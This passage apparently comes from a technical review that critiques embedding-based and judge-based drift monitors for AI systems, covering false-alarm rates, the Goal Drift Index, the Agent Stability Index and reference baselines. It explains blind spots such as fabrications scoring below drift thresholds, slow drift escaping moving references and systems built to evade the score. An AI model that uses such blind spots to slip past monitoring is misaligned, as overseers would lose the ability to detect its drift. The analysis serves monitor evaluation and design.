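The precision is 85/1,084, or about 8%, so about twelve in thirteen alarms are false. At a false-alarm rate of 14%, the precision would be 0.6%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.085%, and showing that would take about 3,500 safe responses with no false alarms.

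A monitor with a precision of 8% can still be useful if its alarms lead to a quick second check. A language-model judge would review 1,084 responses instead of 100,000, though it would not receive the 15 that the monitor missed. Low precision is more harmful if each alarm stops the system. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per response and independent errors, a harmless conversation of 50 responses has a 39% chance of at least one alarm.

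### The Goal Drift Index

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself in repeated cycles. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tested a framework meant to keep this process from changing a model's aims. In each of up to 20 cycles, the language model Qwen3-8B answered a task, and the framework measured the answer's quality, its drift and whether it broke any rules. The results went into the prompt for the next attempt. The tasks came from benchmarks of programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with 63 from each.

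The framework measures drift with the Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four parts. Each part compares the current answers with those of the initial model:

| Part | Weight | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | 0.38 | Half the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two answers |
| Distributional | 0.29 | How far a set of recent embeddings has moved from the initial set |
| Structural | 0.21 | Changes in length, number of lines, lists and code blocks |
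| Lexical | 0.12 | Changes in how often each token occurs |

Embeddings therefore account for two of the parts and 0.67 of the total weight. The framework computes them by averaging the hidden states of a language model, probably Qwen3-8B itself, instead of using a trained embedding model.

To justify the semantic part, (1 − cosine)/2, Sahoo and colleagues write that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces typically have a cosine near zero. An unrelated answer would then have a semantic drift of 0.5. This is true of directions drawn at random, but the averaged hidden states of many language models bunch together (anisotropy). The higher the cosine of unrelated texts, the less a complete change of subject can add to the index:

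| Average cosine of unrelated texts | Semantic drift | Contribution to the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the paper's assumption) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| 0.996 (GPT-2 in Parupudi's tests) | 0.002 | 0.0008 |

The paper doesn't report this average for the hidden states it used, so it is unclear which row applies to the index. Measuring the average would take only a few hundred random pairs of answers.

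Bunching also affects how to read the weights. The researchers call semantic drift the dominant contributor because it has the largest weight, but a part's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. For instance, a semantic drift of 0.05 contributes 0.019, while a lexical drift of 0.4 contributes 0.048 despite its much smaller weight. If the semantic values are all tiny, the fitting procedure may give them a large weight for that reason.

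### Calibration on 54 observations

Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and the alarm threshold to human judgments of whether an answer had drifted. They ran 18 tasks for three cycles each, for a total of 54 observations, although they mention only six calibration tasks in another section. Three cycles of the same task are also far from independent. In the results section, they don't report how many of the 54 answers people labelled as drift, or how well the fitted index predicted those labels.

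The method calls for a separate threshold for each task type, but the results use 0.44 for all three. The researchers also conclude that the weights generalise across task types. They fitted one set of weights and applied it everywhere, so the identical weights in each column of the results are not evidence of this.

### Fabrications below the drift threshold

The most informative results concern truthfulness, where the answers broke the framework's rules 170 times. Of these violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. The average drift on these tasks was 0.354, well below the threshold of 0.44. Separate rule checks detected the violations, which was sensible, since an invented fact can fit into an answer without changing much else. Here are two invented revisions of an answer:

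| Part | New version with a false date | Same claims as a longer list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Distributional | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Structural | 0 | 0.90 |
| Lexical | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Goal Drift Index | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The harmless revision scores about 20 times as high as the fabrication.

The index also hardly distinguishes types of task that had violations from those that had none. Truthfulness tasks had 170 violations and an average drift of 0.354. Programming and mathematics tasks had no violations, yet their average drift was only slightly lower, at 0.320 and 0.330. The standard deviations were about 0.12. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen truthfulness task would have a higher drift than a randomly chosen programming task only about 58% of the time.

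This comparison doesn't show whether the index misses individual fabrications. With an average of 0.354 and a standard deviation of 0.118, almost a quarter of the truthfulness tasks could score above 0.44, and the fabrications could be concentrated among them. To check, one would have to compare the drift scores of answers with and without violations, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

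The number of violations is slightly doubtful. The paper also reports exactly 170 "regressions" (losses of quality), with the same average of 2.7 per truthfulness task. It attributes 117 of them to a single task, but 20 cycles can produce at most 20 if each cycle counts at most once. The same events may appear under both names. If so, most of the violations came from one unusual task, and the average drift over all 63 tasks would be even less informative about them.

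### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a broader index for teams of AI agents, such as a router that passes requests to specialised agents for databases or compliance. The Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four groups. A value of 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Cosine between outputs for equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; calibration of confidence |
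| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; their order; the settings used |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new kinds of error; how often people have to intervene |

The monitor averages the three measures in each group, so the cosine has a weight of 0.30/3 = 0.10. Even if the cosine fell from 1 to 0, the index would only drop from 1 to 0.90, which is still above the alarm threshold of 0.75, so a change in meaning that affects no other measure can't raise an alarm. But the index also covers behaviour that embeddings of the text would miss, such as an agent that starts using different tools.

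An alarm requires an index below 0.75 in three consecutive rolling windows of 50 interactions. If each window starts one interaction after the last, all three share 48 interactions, so one bad stretch can affect them all. Requiring three windows would filter out most random dips if the windows didn't overlap.

The evidence for the index comes entirely from 847 simulated workflows, and Rath took the correct answers from the simulation's own settings. The simulated success rate is 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions about drift and can't show how often real agents drift. The limitations section nevertheless refers to data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, which could mislead a reader who skipped the methods.

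Part of the comparison is also circular. Rath defines drifting systems as those with a low index and reports that people had to intervene about three times as often in them. Since the rate of human intervention is one of the twelve measures in the index, systems with a low index will tend to have more interventions even if the other eleven measures are useless.

Rath concedes that measurements based on embeddings are probably less sensitive than human judgment to subtle shifts in meaning, and offers this to explain why response consistency declined more slowly than the other groups. But response consistency fell by 45% over 500 interactions, almost as much as behavioural boundaries, which fell by 46%. Lower sensitivity is still plausible, because embeddings often score opposing positions on one topic as nearly identical. They could therefore miss Rath's own example of semantic drift, a financial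 agent that gradually moves from stressing risks to stressing opportunities.

### Fixed and moving references

A monitor can compare new outputs with a reference that never changes or with recent outputs. A moving reference can miss slow drift completely. Suppose each output's embedding turns by 2 degrees from the one before, always in the same direction, and the monitor raises an alarm at a cosine distance of 0.05:

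| Output | Distance from the previous output | Distance from the average of the last ten | Distance from the first reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 0.0006 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| 20th | 0.0006 | 0.018 | 0.234 |
| 45th | 0.0006 | 0.018 | 1.000 |

The distance from the fixed reference passes the threshold at the 10th output, but the other two distances never do. (For the 10th output, the average includes the reference itself.) After 45 steps, the output's embedding is at a right angle to the original reference. A z-score doesn't help if the monitor keeps recalculating the mean and standard deviation from recent outputs, because the baseline then drifts with the model.

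Sahoo and colleagues avoid this by measuring drift from the initial model instead of the previous cycle, so that small changes add up. Zanbaghi and colleagues also use a fixed reference, a set of safe responses. Rath's description of the Agent Stability Index is less clear. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline for everything that follows, but describes the cosine as a comparison across time windows. If the monitor compares neighbouring windows, the cosine part of the index has a moving reference.

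Fixed references also have drawbacks. Legitimate changes accumulate just as drift does, so if an agent takes on new kinds of work, its monitor will eventually raise a false alarm. Twenty interactions may also be too few to cover what the agent normally does. Sahoo and colleagues point out that if the initial model is already misaligned, their index measures distance from misaligned behavior.

One compromise is to update the reference deliberately and test each change, as *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) does in a monitor for coding assistants. Users mark alarms as right or wrong, and the system uses their answers to propose new reference texts and weights. It accepts them only if they improve detection on a test set of 100 prompts. This prevents unnoticed deterioration on that test set, though repeated updates could fit the references too closely to those prompts.

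### How far answers move without any drift

To choose a threshold, an operator needs the null distribution for a model that hasn't drifted. Some variation occurs even when nothing in the request changes. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to gpt-4o-mini and a small Llama model. The table gives the number of different outputs as a share of all runs. A temperature of 0 is the setting that should make a model's output as repeatable as possible:

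| Prompt and temperature | gpt-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical, temperature 0 | 24% | 9% |
| Reworded, temperature 0 | 57% | 27% |
| Identical, temperature 0.7 | 99% | 99% |

These figures count any change in wording as a difference, so many of the differing outputs may have the same meaning. They still show that "no drift" cannot be defined as identical text.

In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) reworded prompts for ten tasks while trying to keep the meaning, then measured how much each model's answers varied by computing cosine distances between their embeddings. The average distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, an older and much smaller model.

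One can roughly compare this with the threshold of 0.23 in the sleeper-agent study. If any two answers have a cosine similarity of s, a new answer has a distance of about 1 − √s from the average of many others. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, s is 0.58, so the distance is 0.24. A typical harmless answer to a reworded prompt would therefore be just above the threshold, and a monitor using it could flag about half of such answers.

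This probably overstates the problem for a well-run current system. The models are old, and half of the runs used a temperature of 1.3, which makes outputs unusually random. Some rewordings also changed the tone or added a scenario, which a good model might reasonably answer in a different style. But ordinary users reword their questions too, so a test with five fixed questions, like the one Zanbaghi and colleagues used, leaves out a major source of false alarms.

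A large distance also doesn't mean that behaviour has changed. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models programming problems and altered the prompts step by step, for example by replacing a common word with technical jargon. They used Sentence-BERT to compare each explanation a model gave with its explanation for the original prompt. Replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one moved the median explanation by a distance of about 0.24. Of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more, over half came with code that still passed the original tests.

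The wording of the reference text can matter just as much. Wang's monitor compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. Its score is the prompt's average cosine similarity to the three closest good descriptions minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. The first descriptions were general rules such as "verify before claiming done", and they gave an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance. Wang rewrote them as first-person sentences about specific tasks, such as checking that a website works by loading it, and the AUROC rose to 0.79 with the same embedding model and formula. Wang attributes the gain to grammar, but the new sentences also contain concrete technical words that real prompts are likely to share.

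This monitor checks only the user's prompts, not the assistant's answers, so it can at best predict that the assistant is about to go wrong. It also raised false alarms about automated system messages whose technical vocabulary resembled the bad descriptions. Wang estimates that filtering out these messages removed about 80% of the false alarms.

Finally, the test itself can produce the drift. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied whether an agent loses its assigned identity in very long conversations. Tanner filled the agent's context with bureaucratic text, asked it fixed questions and compared how its answers began, without using embeddings. With about 143,000 and 259,000 tokens of filler, the differences between its answers had shrunk by a statistically significant amount. But the filler was a single repeated passage, and when Tanner used varied text, the answers showed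 no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. The proposed alarm thresholds came from the repetitive version, so Tanner says they need recalibration. A significance test couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the shrinkage was real but had been attributed to the wrong cause.

### Checks against human judgment

None of the three main designs has a published test against independent human labels. Zanbaghi and colleagues knew which prompts contained the trigger, which gave them reliable labels for that one behaviour only. Sahoo and colleagues used human labels to fit their index, and Rath's labels come from the simulation. A system designed to evade the score might also succeed against any of the three designs, a weakness that Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in theirs.

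Newer work often uses language models as judges instead. Wang tested the final monitor on real coding sessions and obtained an AUROC of 0.83, but a language model supplied the labels. *The Wording Effect* (2026) measures drift by whether a model's answers become right or wrong when someone rewords the question, which is closer to what matters than a distance between embeddings. Language models judge whether the reworded question still means the same and whether the answer is correct. Swapping the models in these roles changed the results only slightly, but the authors acknowledge that all the models could make the same mistakes.

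*DART* (2026) does include a human check, though for a language-model judge and not for embeddings. The judge looks for cases in which a retrained model's explanations have become more harmful. Two people labelled 200 cases, and the judge's decisions compare with their consensus as follows:

| | People found drift | People found no drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge found drift | 82 | 15 |
| Judge found no drift | 20 | 83 |

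The judge's precision is 84.5% and its recall is 80.4%, but about half of these cases were drift. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 98 cases without drift (15%). If only 1 case in 1,000 were drift, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.5%.

Most of the 20 cases the judge missed contained no openly harmful language. In some of them, the explanation discussed a harmful premise as if it were normal. A monitor based on cosine distance would probably struggle with the same cases, since the topic and most of the vocabulary can stay the same.
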